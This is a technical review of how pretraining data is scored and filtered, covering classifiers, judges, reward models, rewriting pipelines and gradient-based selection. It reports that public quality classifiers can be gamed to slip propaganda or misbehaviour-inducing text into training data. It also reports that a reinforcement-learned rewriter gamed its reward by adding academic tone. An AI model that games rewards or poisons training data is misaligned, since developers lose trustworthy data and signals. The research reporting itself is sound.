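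Comparing the two fastText columns shows how much the labels matter, because DCLM's classifier is also a fastText model. Changing the training examples raised the AUC on the hand-picked pages from 0.648 to 0.746. Using a stronger model with the same labels raised it further, to 0.913. The stronger model made more difference than the better labels on those pages, but the labels made more difference in the other two tests.

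Reflection points out that agreeing with human judgements doesn't guarantee more efficient training, so its main test was an ablation in which only the ranking differed. Each classifier sorted the same English web corpus into quality tiers. Reflection repeated the tiers on the same schedule each time, then trained a ladder of models on the result.

Averaged over the ladder, the stronger model's ranking had a compute efficiency of 1.35 relative to DCLM's, meaning that training with DCLM's ranking would take 35% more computation to reach the same loss on general web text. The difference is far larger than the 5% that Reflection treats as noise. As controls, Reflection also measured the loss on code and STEM text, where it expected little change because only the English web data differed.

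The three tests don't all rank the classifiers in the same order, although Reflection says they do and concludes that the cheap tests are good proxies for the expensive one. DCLM's classifier beats FineWeb-Edu's on the hand-picked pages but loses to it on the other two tests, so at least one test must rank those two wrongly. The evidence better supports the claim that Reflection's stronger model is the best of the four.

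Reflection's comparison also depends on the choice to measure loss on general web text. DCLM chose its classifier by benchmark scores, and FineWeb-Edu improved models' exam results but made them worse at predicting ordinary web pages. A filter that favours explanations could therefore do worse in Reflection's comparison and still produce a model that answers more questions correctly. Reflection checks later test results before it accepts a change, but the 1.35 figure doesn't measure them.

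The company trained separate classifiers for code and STEM by the same general procedure. It deleted English and STEM pages that scored below a threshold, but deleted a code page only if the page had both a suspicious feature and a low quality score. This keeps unusual but good pages that heuristic filters alone might delete, and normal-looking pages that the classifier underrates.

### How a judge's grades shape the heuristic filters

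Reflection also used a judge's grades to find its heuristic filters, comparing rules by their efficiency e(F), the rise in the average grade divided by the share of tokens removed. This has a simpler meaning than the formula suggests. Let r be the share of tokens a rule removes, K the average grade of the text it keeps and R the average grade of the text it removes. The average grade of all the text is then

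(1 − r) · K + r · R

Subtracting this from K leaves r · (K − R), and dividing by r gives

e(F) = K − R

A rule's efficiency is therefore the average grade of the kept text minus that of the deleted text. In the earlier example of a rule with an efficiency of 1, the kept text averaged 1.7 and the deleted text 0.7.

The measure ignores how much text a rule removes, so a rule that deletes only a handful of terrible pages rates as very efficient even though it is almost useless. To account for volume, Reflection plots the average grade against the total number of tokens removed. Deleting documents in order of the judge's grades, from worst to best, gives the best possible curve. Reflection uses this curve as an upper limit for rules that rely on simple features such as document length.

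The people who checked each promising rule sometimes changed its threshold or chose a lower-ranked rule instead. Their review is important because the search selects features that separate high grades from low ones. If the judge is biased, for example by grading informal writing too low, the search will tend to find rules that delete such writing.

### Rewriting a page to raise its score

A page can get a much higher score without any new information. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had a large language model, Qwen2.5 72B, rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia. They told the model to keep every fact, add nothing new and stay within about 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two of NVIDIA's, which are named after the language models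 that graded their training pages.

| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Pages newly reaching 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, Mixtral grades | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron grades | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but its main text gives 6% and reports the 7% figure for the Mixtral version. Both figures are large for a filter that normally keeps about 8% of FineWeb. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose the least, but the filter still passed about 1% of the rewritten pages at a stricter threshold of 4.

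One example is a customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea. The original begins with "Ok" and describes putting the chocolate chips straight into the cup. The rewritten version has a heading about preparing "a notable cup of tea" and calls the reviewer "the user". Its score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds up to 3, so FineWeb-Edu would now keep it. A blog post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. A description of a lesson on binary code, which already had a high score, stayed at about 4.2.

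Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted pages into 26 domains and took 20,000 from each. The rewritten versions had higher average scores than the originals in every domain.

Some of this increase is justified, because the rubric rewards coherent writing and a clear, consistent style, and a rewrite can improve both. The same facts may also be more useful for training when they are better organised, which is one reason NVIDIA rephrases web pages for its dataset. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't train models on the rewritten pages, so their results don't show that including them in training data would do harm. But nobody would use either version of the tea review to teach a class, so its score can't be a good measure of educational value.

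To find out if the judge was partly to blame, the researchers asked master's students to grade 100 pages with the FineWeb-Edu rubric. Three students graded each page, and on average they gave 0.77 points less than Llama 3.1 70B, a later version of the judge used for FineWeb-Edu. A classifier trained on grades this generous will also score pages generously. The 0.77-point gap doesn't apply to web pages in general, because the researchers chose the 100 pages from those whose scores had changed most after rewriting. The students may also grade more harshly than teachers would.

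A constant bonus of 0.77 points wouldn't matter much, because the developer could raise the threshold to compensate. A bonus that goes mainly to encyclopedic prose matters more, because it changes how the pages rank. This bonus also gives website owners a way to get their pages into training data. FineWeb-Edu's classifier is public, so anyone can score a page, rewrite it and check that it now passes. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone could use this to spread propaganda or to plant text that makes a model misbehave.

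This experiment doesn't show whether the classifiers favour Wikipedia's style or the prose of language models. Qwen wrote all the rewritten pages, so they have both. A useful control would be to have Qwen rewrite the pages in their original style, or to have people rewrite them in Wikipedia's style.

The difference matters because more and more of the web is written by AI. Hugging Face counted phrases that ChatGPT often used, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", in each Common Crawl snapshot. Their frequency was roughly constant until early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply. Models trained on the recent snapshots did well, so the AI-written text didn't seem to do drastic harm at that scale. But if classifiers do score such text higher than human writing, filtered datasets will contain a larger share of it than the web does.

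### Other languages

The language model that graded pages for FineWeb-Edu saw English pages, so the FineWeb-Edu threshold may not mean the same thing in another language. Ostendorff found that DCLM's classifier scores non-English sites higher than English ones, while NVIDIA's does the opposite. A developer who used the same threshold for every language would select too many non-English pages with DCLM's classifier and too few with NVIDIA's.

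The obvious solution is to have a judge grade pages in each language, but this depends on how well the judge handles that language, which is a problem for languages with little text online. Another option is to translate the graded English pages and keep their grades. This requires no new grading, but it assumes that translation preserves a page's quality, and the tea review shows how much rewriting can change a score. A classifier trained on translations might also learn to recognise signs of translation instead of good writing.

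Reflection used a program called GlotLID to identify the language of each of Beam's non-English web pages, then processed the pages with versions of its filters and quality scores adapted to that language. It doesn't publish non-English equivalents of its three tests, so readers can't compare the quality scores for these languages with the English ones.

### Replacing the rules and the text extractor

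All these pipelines grade a page only after an extractor has turned it into text and heuristic rules have removed many pages. Grading can't repair a good page that the extractor has damaged. In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, Liang (2026) instead gives the language model the raw HTML and a written specification of useful training data. The model either turns the page into clean training text or discards it.

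This produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's from the same pool of Common Crawl pages. Liang trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters and measured their loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of the test text. This measure allows fair comparisons between models that split text into different tokens. Models trained on the new data had a lower loss than those trained on either older dataset, by up to 12.9%.

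The result challenges very strict filters. DCLM's classifier keeps a tenth of the documents it scores, which worked better than keeping more in its developers' experiments. Liang's larger dataset suggests that many of the discarded pages are useful if their text is cleaned up first. But the language model both selects the pages and extracts their text, so the comparison doesn't show how much each step contributes. A lower loss also isn't the same as higher accuracy, which DCLM's developers used to make their choices.

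Running a large model on every raw page would take far too much computation, so Liang distilled it into a cascade of three small models: a fastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters and another with 68 million. In a cascade, the model that needs the least computation typically classifies the easy pages and passes the rest on. Liang's cascade agreed with the large model on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard a page.

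How good 94.6% agreement is depends on how many pages the large model discards. If it discarded 90% of them, a program that rejected everything would agree with it 90% of the time. If the cascade also discarded 90%, their 94.6% agreement would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, which is good but leaves plenty of disagreement about which pages to keep.

The cascade's data nevertheless produced better models than the large model's own selection, cutting the best loss by a further 5.3% to 9.1% for the two larger sizes. The cascade may have averaged out some of the large model's random mistakes, as Essential AI's small labelling model perhaps did. Another possible reason is that the cascade is faster, so it can process more pages and give the models more fresh text. Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens, and released the code and models needed to reproduce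 it.

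## Reward models and preference judgements as data scores

The judges behind FineWeb-Edu and Beam score one page at a time. A developer can instead collect many judgements of which of two texts is better and use them to train a reward model, which gives each text a score.

Reward models come from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot writes several answers to a prompt and people choose the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot by trial and error to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

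### Turning comparisons into scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If texts A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A's score is 1.1 higher, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−1.1)), which is about 1/1.33, or 75%, and the odds are about three to one. Doubling the gap to 2.2 squares the odds to about nine to one, or 90%.

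During training, the reward model scores both texts in a pair and receives a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability it assigned to the text the judge preferred. The penalty is 0.29 when P is 75% and 1.39 when P is 25%. Developers usually build such a model by taking a language model and replacing its last layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a single number, as Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *WorldPM*.

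### How a reward model differs from a quality classifier

A quality classifier like DCLM's learns from single documents labelled by source, while a reward model learns from pairs of texts in which a person or a language model has picked the better one, even if both are good or both are bad.

A classifier's score estimates how much more common a text is in the reference set than on the web, so a score of 0.75 can be interpreted by itself. A reward model's score is meaningful only relative to the model's other scores, because adding 10 to all of them would leave the gaps between them, and therefore the predicted preferences, unchanged. A developer using a reward model has to choose a threshold by looking at examples, or keep a fixed share of the texts.

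In RLHF, both texts in a pair answer the same prompt, so training constrains only the differences between scores for answers to that prompt. A model could add 10 to its scores for all answers to chemistry questions without increasing its training loss. Its scores may still be comparable across subjects, but training doesn't require this, so a reward model made for chatbots isn't an obvious choice for ranking unrelated web pages.

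The two methods merge if the pairs come from a reference set and the web. Suppose each pair has one document from each, and the reference document always wins. Let R(x) be the density ratio, p_ref(x)/p_web(x). For two documents x and y, the odds that x is the one from the reference set are

(p_ref(x) · p_web(y))/(p_web(x) · p_ref(y)) = R(x)/R(y)

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that x wins are e^(s_x − s_y). The two expressions are equal if s is log R plus any constant. An ideal reward model trained on these pairs would therefore rank documents in the same order as an ideal quality classifier.

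In RLHF, the reward for an answer depends on how much more likely the ideal chatbot is to write it than the original chatbot, which is also a density ratio. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) based their reward model, POLAR, on this ratio in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. They pretrained it to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model, and only then trained it on human rankings. With 7 billion parameters, POLAR predicted preferences 5.8 percentage points better on average than the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM. But POLAR compares each answer with a reference answer, which WorldPM is not given.

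### From forum votes to preference models

Human judgements are expensive, so Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic looked for preferences that people had already expressed online. To build a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, they needed reward models, which they called preference models, that could learn from a small number of human comparisons. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) adds a stage called preference model pretraining, in which the model first learns from millions of public comparison pairs.

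In the pairs from Reddit and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, the text with more votes counted as the better one. The Wikipedia pairs came from edits that reversed suspected vandalism, and the restored version counted as better. Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs, Wikipedia supplied 1.4 million, and Stack Exchange supplied about 70% of the combined set.

Votes had already helped to choose GPT-2's training text and DCLM's reference set, which draws on one of the same Reddit forums. A reward model trained on votes can also score text that nobody has voted on.

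The extra stage helped most when human comparisons were scarce. With only 500 comparisons, it clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters, but not smaller ones.

Surprisingly, the public data worked better after Askell and colleagues discarded part of the ranking. They replaced each pair of texts with two new pairs. One ranks the better text with "GOOD" in front above the same text with "BAD" in front, and the other ranks the worse text with "BAD" in front above the same text with "GOOD" in front. The model then judges one text at a time, as a quality classifier does, and the gap between the text's "GOOD" and "BAD" scores gives the odds that it is good. This change raised later accuracy by about 5 points with 500 human comparisons and 2 points with 5,000.

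They suspect that a detailed ranking hinders the model when the new judges have different tastes, because the model has to unlearn that ranking. To test this, they trained models on made-up symbols with an arbitrary order. Models that had first learned a heavily shuffled version of the order needed more examples than a model with no earlier training to learn the correct one. By the same logic, a score based on one community's votes could be a bad starting point for judging text by another standard.

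Learning only from comparisons also transferred badly, possibly because the model relied on trivial cues such as length. Adding next-token prediction on the better text fixed this. The researchers mention that preference models can serve as filters, but they tested them for building assistants, not for choosing pretraining data.

*WorldPM*, from Alibaba and Fudan University, did this on a larger scale. For each forum post, the researchers sampled two replies and labelled the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as better. They first trained separate versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The table shows how often each version picked the better of two answers on three tests, where guessing would score about 50%.

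| Source of the votes | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Human votes on chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 69.0% | 60.9% | 60.2% |
| Reddit | 77.0% | 60.7% | 55.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 84.4% | 72.5% | 62.8% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.9% |

Stack Exchange was the best source on all three, perhaps because its users vote on whether an answer solves a technical problem, while Reddit users also upvote jokes. Votes from the mathematics site alone worked nearly as well or better, so the model had learned something about good answers that isn't specific to one subject.

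The researchers then trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. With more data and larger models, the scorers got steadily better at spotting answers that were well written but wrong, incomplete or off topic. On questions with a correct answer, mainly the larger models improved. Tests of subjective preference showed no clear trend. The researchers think this is because some of these tests reward a particular style, such as longer answers, while style affected WorldPM's scores less as the model grew.

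This result is encouraging for data selection, because FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave a page a higher score when only its style changed. However, *WorldPM* tested answers to questions, and a model that can distinguish a good answer from a polished bad one may not judge web pages as well.

### QuRating's comparisons of web documents

A pretraining corpus needs scores that work across subjects, so *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project by WebOrganizer's first author, compared passages from unrelated documents. It showed GPT-3.5 two passages of up to 512 tokens and asked which had the more polished and beautiful writing style. It repeated the comparison for facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs.

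They used comparisons because GPT-3.5 seemed better at them than at grading. In one test, they ranked ten documents by writing style and checked how well GPT-3.5 agreed. Its comparisons had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.79 with their ranking, while its grades from 1 to 10 had 0.61. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Ignoring ties, the comparisons got about 90% of the 45 pairs right and the grades about 80%. Ten documents is a very small sample, and a stronger judge might grade more reliably.

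GPT-3.5 compared 250,000 pairs of passages on each of four criteria. It judged every pair in both orders, because language models tend to favour a passage for its position in the prompt. A 1.3-billion-parameter model then learned from these judgements to predict a Bradley–Terry score for each criterion, and it agreed with over 93% of held-out judgements. Scoring 260 billion tokens with this model took 520 GPU-hours.

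To select 30 billion of these tokens, Wettig and colleagues drew documents at random, with probabilities proportional to

e^(s/τ)

Here s is the document's score, scaled so that the standard deviation over the corpus is 1, and τ is a setting called the temperature. When τ is near zero, the rule selects the highest-scoring documents, and when τ is very high, the scores have no effect. With τ at 2, a document one standard deviation above average is e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely to be drawn as an average one.

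They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection. The table shows accuracy on three groups of tests, the average over all ten tests, and perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better.

| Selection | Reading | Common sense | Knowledge | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.9% | 55.0% | 14.9% | 44.9% | 8.96 |
| Educational value, top only | 54.7% | 54.9% | 14.4% | 46.7% | 10.59 |
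| Educational value, sampled | 53.3% | 56.3% | 15.7% | 46.7% | 8.91 |
| Facts, top only | 54.3% | 51.7% | 15.5% | 45.8% | 10.56 |
| Facts, sampled | 52.7% | 55.6% | 15.6% | 46.2% | 8.91 |
| Expertise, top only | 52.8% | 48.7% | 14.3% | 43.9% | 11.54 |
| Expertise, sampled | 52.7% | 55.5% | 15.0% | 46.0% | 8.93 |
| Writing style, top only | 49.3% | 53.3% | 13.5% | 43.4% | 10.53 |
| Writing style, sampled | 51.0% | 55.8% | 14.1% | 45.0% | 8.90 |
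| Random, 50% more text | 52.9% | 57.0% | 15.9% | 46.8% | 8.46 |

Taking only the top documents made perplexity much worse for every criterion and lowered average accuracy for three of the four. For educational value the averages tied, but the top documents gave better results on reading and slightly worse results on the other two groups. The researchers think the highest-rated documents cover too little of the range of text a model needs. The effect is clearest for expertise, where training on difficult documents lowered the common sense score by 6.3 points. However, DCLM got its best core score with a strict cut-off, so sampling isn't always better.

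Sampling by educational value raised scores on all ten tests and produced a model that nearly matched one trained on 50% more random text. Selecting for writing style gave the lowest perplexity of any selection of the same size but hardly improved accuracy, so a developer who measured only perplexity would have chosen the wrong criterion.

The ratings also had flaws. Some documents got high marks for educational value because they were about schools or universities, even though they taught nothing. English Wikipedia articles were rated higher than those in other languages, although GPT-3.5 was prompted to ignore language.

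QuRating's sampling rule has a precise connection to RLHF. If p is the distribution of documents in the corpus, the new distribution q that maximises

average score − τ · KL(q ‖ p)

is proportional to p · e^(s/τ). This is the same objective that RLHF uses, with the corpus in place of the original chatbot. The KL term penalises moving too far from the starting point, and the temperature sets the size of the penalty. Choosing documents this way therefore approximates training on random documents and then using RLHF to make the model write higher-rated ones.

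A successor, *Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026), uses the same scorers to filter training data and to provide rewards for training a chatbot. GPT-4.1-mini compared passages from FineWeb-Edu on six criteria, including factual accuracy and how well the material is structured for teaching. The best scorer predicted 91.7% of unseen judgements. Small models trained with data it had filtered did better on average over nine benchmarks than models trained on FineWeb-Edu, though the gains came from only some of the tests and each result rests on a single run. The scores were then used as rewards when training a chatbot to answer educational questions. When they were combined with rewards for the structure of the answers, a judge model preferred the resulting responses to those of the original chatbot.

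### What developers report using

Alibaba is the clearest case of a large developer using reward models on pretraining data. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the company used two of its earlier models to generate synthetic text about mathematics, code and general knowledge, then filtered the text with a general reward model and one specialised in mathematics. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) states that the company trained the mathematical reward model on 206,000 problems in English, each with six candidate answers.

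For web text, Alibaba used a judge instead of a reward model. Its previous chat model, Qwen2-Instruct, scored documents on several dimensions. The company credits better filtering and other changes to its data for the corpus's growth from 7 to 18 trillion tokens. It doesn't publish the reward models' thresholds, how much synthetic text they removed, or an ablation without them.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model that ranked and filtered synthetic conversations after pretraining, when the base model was being trained to be an assistant. Over 98% of the data for this stage was synthetic. NVIDIA built the reward model from the finished base model, so it can't have filtered the pretraining data.

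NVIDIA also trained its reward model on grades instead of pairwise comparisons. People rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the model learned to predict all five ratings. NVIDIA found that grades were better than comparisons for distinguishing helpful answers from ones that were merely long. The method is close to the one used for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, except that the reward model scores answers to prompts instead of web pages.

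The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists scoring by a reward model or judge as a typical step in cleaning up synthetic data. *FineInstructions* (2026) converts pretraining documents into questions and answers, and notes that this format lets developers use existing reward and judge models. Its pipeline uses a judge with 3.8 billion parameters and keeps the pairs that score at least 4 out of 5.

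These reports describe reward models for synthetic text and for later training, but none describes one ranking the ordinary web pages in a frontier model's pretraining corpus. QuRating did this, but only in an experiment with small models. Reflection used comparisons between pages to test Beam's classifiers, not to train them. Closed laboratories may do more. Human preferences can also affect web data indirectly, because the judge models that grade pages are usually chat models already trained on preferences.

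### Training a rewriter to raise the score

Strict filters discard most web pages, so some developers have language models rewrite the weaker ones. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *RePro*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model to do this. The model writes eight versions of each page. The training algorithm scores them and makes the model more likely to produce versions like those that scored above average.

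Most of the reward is for raising the page's score from DataMan, a small language model that grades text on many criteria. Three further rewards are for staying faithful to the original: the rewrite must have a similar meaning (measured by BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words), keep the same kind of structure, and be at most 25% longer.

Yu and Xiong ran a 1-billion-parameter rewriter on 72 billion tokens of web text for the smaller models and 144 billion for the largest. They used DCLM's classifier to select the best original and rewritten pages, in equal amounts. The table compares this mix with the best original pages alone and with ReWire, which prompts a 70-billion-parameter model to rewrite pages. The scoring method is close to DCLM's core score, with minor changes to the tests.

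| Size of the trained model | Original pages only | With ReWire | With RePro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 19.0 | 20.1 | 21.7 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.6 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| 2.8 billion | 35.4 | 35.6 | 36.7 |

Rewriting 72 billion tokens this way took 727 GPU-hours, including training the rewriter, compared with 63,360 for ReWire. Yu and Xiong also trained a model on original pages with the same total computation as RePro, and it scored 27.9 against RePro's 29.7. That baseline was weak, though. It used four times as many pages, including lower-quality ones, and scored below the 28.6 that a much shorter run reached with only the best pages.

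They also found that the best score for selecting pages was not the best reward for rewriting them. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 28.6 when trained on original pages selected with DCLM's classifier, 25.6 with DataMan and 25.0 with random selection. But when they used DCLM's classifier as the reward, the rewriter quickly learned to get high scores by writing in an academic tone. DataMan, which had barely beaten random selection, worked well as a reward. A third reward, which measured how much training on a page would improve a model, also failed, because the rewriter couldn't find changes that reliably raised it and eventually stopped changing the pages.

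A flaw in a score can spread much further when a model is trained to rewrite pages for a higher score than when the score is only used to rank and select them. Keeping the top tenth of a corpus can make any kind of text at most ten times as common. If one page in a million scores highly because of a flaw in the classifier, at most one in 100,000 of the selected pages will be of that kind. Rewriting has no such limit, because the model tries many versions of each page and learns whatever raises the score. Text that exploits the flaw can therefore end up in every rewritten page, even if almost no real pages contain it.

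DCLM's classifier is especially easy to game because its score depends only on words and short phrases. It is useful for choosing between pages that people wrote, where academic vocabulary often comes with a careful explanation, but the rewriter can add the vocabulary without the explanation.

DataMan has flaws too. When Yu and Xiong removed the faithfulness rewards, DataMan's score rose sharply while the rewrites drifted from the originals in meaning, structure and length. A 400-million-parameter model trained on these rewrites scored 19.5, compared with 21.7 when all the rewards were used. Training on rewrites from the same rewriter before any reinforcement learning gave a slightly better score, 19.8. Gao found a milder version of this problem with strict filters.

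### Judging text during pretraining

All these methods prepare the data before pretraining starts. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) use a judge during pretraining itself. Their method, self-improving pretraining, splits each document into a beginning and the next 128 tokens. A finished model then judges several possible continuations, which can include the original, a rewritten version and up to 16 attempts by the model in training. Training makes the best continuation more likely and, in most versions, the worst one less likely.

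This lets developers keep text that they would otherwise filter out. If a document begins with abuse, the judge can favour a continuation that turns away from it, and the model learns how to respond to such text. Early in training, the judge usually picks the original or rewritten continuation because the model's own attempts are poor. It picks the model's attempts more often as they improve.

Tan and colleagues mostly continued training a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. When they trained for quality, the judge preferred the new model's text to the original model's 86.3% of the time. Training for factual accuracy raised the average on factuality tests from 42.3 to 57.6, and training for safety raised the safety average from 76.9 to 91.1. Training for one of these goals didn't achieve the others, so developers have to include everything they care about in the reward.

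The 86.3% probably overstates the improvement in quality, because the judge that chose the training text also graded the results, using the same prompt. The model may partly have learned to produce the kind of text this judge selects. Standard benchmarks, which don't depend on a judge, rose by a modest 3.2 points, from 47.6 to 50.8. The safety result is more independent, because one model judged the continuations during training and another did the final grading.

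The judge was essential when the model learned from its own writing. Without one, a model trained on its own single attempts ended up producing meaningless strings of words and symbols. A safety score alone wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the strings were safe.

The researchers also trained models from scratch. Ordinary pretraining on rewritten continuations raised the safety score from 85.2 to 96.7, and adding the judge and the model's own attempts raised it only to 97.5. The judge made a much larger difference to quality. In comparisons with text from the original Llama model, text from the model trained with the judge won 32.4% of the time, while text from the model trained on rewrites alone won 1.6%.

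This method takes far more computation than filtering. A quality classifier reads each document once, but comparing 16 attempts with one another takes 120 judgements for every 128 tokens of text. Tan and colleagues also tried comparing all the attempts with a single one, which needs far fewer judgements but gave worse results.

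## Scores based on a document's effect on training

Classifiers, judges and reward models score a document by its text, and the developer then has to train a model to find out whether high-scoring text helps. The developer can instead estimate how training on the document affects a model and use that estimate as the score. To do this, the developer picks a target, such as a set of questions or a sample of text the model should predict well. A document scores highly if training on it lowers the model's loss on the target.

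### The effect of one training step

The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. When a model trains on a document, the algorithm moves the parameters a small step against the document's gradient. If η is the size of the step, the target loss changes by approximately

−η · (g_target · g_doc)

Here g_target and g_doc are the gradients of the loss on the target and on the document. The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. If the sum is positive, a step that improves the model on the document also improves it on the target.

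Suppose a model has two parameters, the step size is 0.1 and the target's gradient is (2, 1). A document with the gradient (1, 1) has a dot product with the target's gradient of 2 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 3, so training on it lowers the target loss by about 0.3. For a document with the gradient (−1, 1), the dot product is −2 + 1 = −1, so the target loss rises by about 0.1. That document may be well written and accurate, but training on it moves the first parameter in the direction that raises the target loss.

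The classic version, called an influence function, concerns a fully trained model. It estimates how the target loss would change if the document had counted slightly more throughout training:

−g_target · H⁻¹ · g_doc

H is the Hessian, a table of how each parameter's gradient changes as each parameter changes. For a model with a billion parameters, it has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Even with approximation, the computation required has limited the use of influence functions on large language models, according to *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026).

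### Predicting the effect with a small model

*MATES* (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024) directly measures how individual documents in a sample affect training. Starting from a partly trained model, it trains on one document for one step and records how far the target loss falls. With a 1-billion-parameter model, each measurement takes about 2.5 seconds on one GPU, and the 160,000 measurements needed take about 14 hours on eight GPUs. A small language model, BERT-base, learns to predict these scores from the text and then scores the whole corpus.

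The researchers randomly sampled a fifth of the C4 corpus, giving documents with higher predicted scores a greater chance of selection, and trained the model on that sample for 10,000 steps. They then repeated the measurements with the updated model and selected again. Their target was LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

On nine other tests, average accuracy rose from 44.5% with random selection to 45.8% for a model with 410 million parameters, and from 46.4% to 47.5% for one with 1 billion. The larger model matched the random baseline's final accuracy with 43% of the total computation, including the selection step, which used 11.5% of the full run's computation. A simpler method, removing passages with similar meanings without any quality score, reached 47.1% at the larger size, only 0.4 percentage points lower.

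Repeating the measurement mattered because a document's value changed as the model learned, which a fixed quality score can't reflect. Among 80,000 documents, a Wikipedia passage about American football had the second-highest score after 20,000 steps but ranked about 23,000th after 30,000 steps. Part of this drop may be noise, since each score comes from a single step. But predictors trained on one checkpoint and never updated had a correlation below 0.5 with the measured scores, compared with about 0.7 for the updated predictor late in training.

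### Using models that already exist

Developers have trained hundreds of public models on different data, and anyone can measure their losses and benchmark scores. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) used 90 of these models to score websites without training new ones. They measured how well each model predicted text from 9,841 sites, then calculated how strongly low loss on each site's text correlated with high benchmark scores across the models.

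A correlation doesn't show that training on a site makes a model better. The researchers therefore assume that a model's benchmark error rises with a weighted sum of its losses on all the sites, plus some noise. If the weights are positive, sampling each site in proportion to its weight makes the training loss equal to that sum, so reducing the training loss should also reduce benchmark error. The researchers prove that, under further assumptions about the losses, their correlations rank the sites in the same order as these weights. Real losses are unlikely to satisfy those assumptions exactly, so the method still needs testing.

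They selected the sites with the highest correlations and trained a fastText classifier to recognise pages like theirs. In preregistered experiments with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, this classifier beat DCLM's on raw web text but gave no benefit on text that DCLM's developers had already filtered. There had been a sign of this in the correlations, which all lay between 0.23 and 0.33 on the filtered text and so differed little between sites.

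*Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to single documents. Its method, PreSelect, ranks six Llama models by their average score on 12 benchmarks. A document's score is the share of model pairs in which the higher-ranked model has the lower loss on that document. Six models make 15 pairs, so a document for which this is true in 12 pairs scores 12/15, or 0.8. The researchers scored 900,000 documents from 3,000 sites, then trained a fastText classifier on about 200,000 of the highest-scoring documents and about 200,000 of the lowest-scoring.

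The table shows average accuracy over seven tests for models with 1 billion parameters. Most of the models were trained on 30 billion tokens selected from a pool of 300 billion, and the one in the last row was trained on the whole pool.

| Training text | Tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 billion | 28.1% |
| Sites with the highest correlations | 30 billion | 28.6% |
| Classifier trained on those sites | 30 billion | 29.3% |
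| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 30 billion | 31.1% |
| DCLM's classifier | 30 billion | 31.2% |
| PreSelect | 30 billion | 33.4% |
| Whole pool | 300 billion | 31.3% |

PreSelect also scored higher than DCLM's classifier at 3 billion parameters, 39.5% against 37.8%. It achieved these gains on text that had already been filtered with heuristics and deduplicated, whereas Thrush and colleagues found no benefit on their filtered pool. Shum and colleagues suggest that the results differ because scoring a whole site lets in its bad pages, and because models from different families respond differently to benchmark prompts, which makes their ranking noisy. When Shum and colleagues tried a mixture of families themselves, the selected data did no better than randomly chosen text.

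Using a single model family also has a drawback. Ranking Llama models by benchmark score probably comes close to ranking them by size, so PreSelect may favour whatever text larger models predict better. Wikipedia supplied the most text in PreSelect's selection, but four of the top eight sites host fan fiction or erotic stories. Such text can evidently be useful for training, though a developer might want to exclude some of it for other reasons.

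### Differentiating through training

In *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind train a scoring model by working out how its scores affect another model's learning. The scoring model, the DataRater, has 50 million parameters and gives every document in a batch a score φ. The documents then count towards the training step with weights of

e^φ(x) / (sum of e^φ over the batch)

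The researchers train a language model for two steps on data weighted by the DataRater, then measure the model's loss on held-out text. They work backward through both steps to calculate how a small change to each of the DataRater's parameters would have changed that loss, and use the result to adjust the DataRater.

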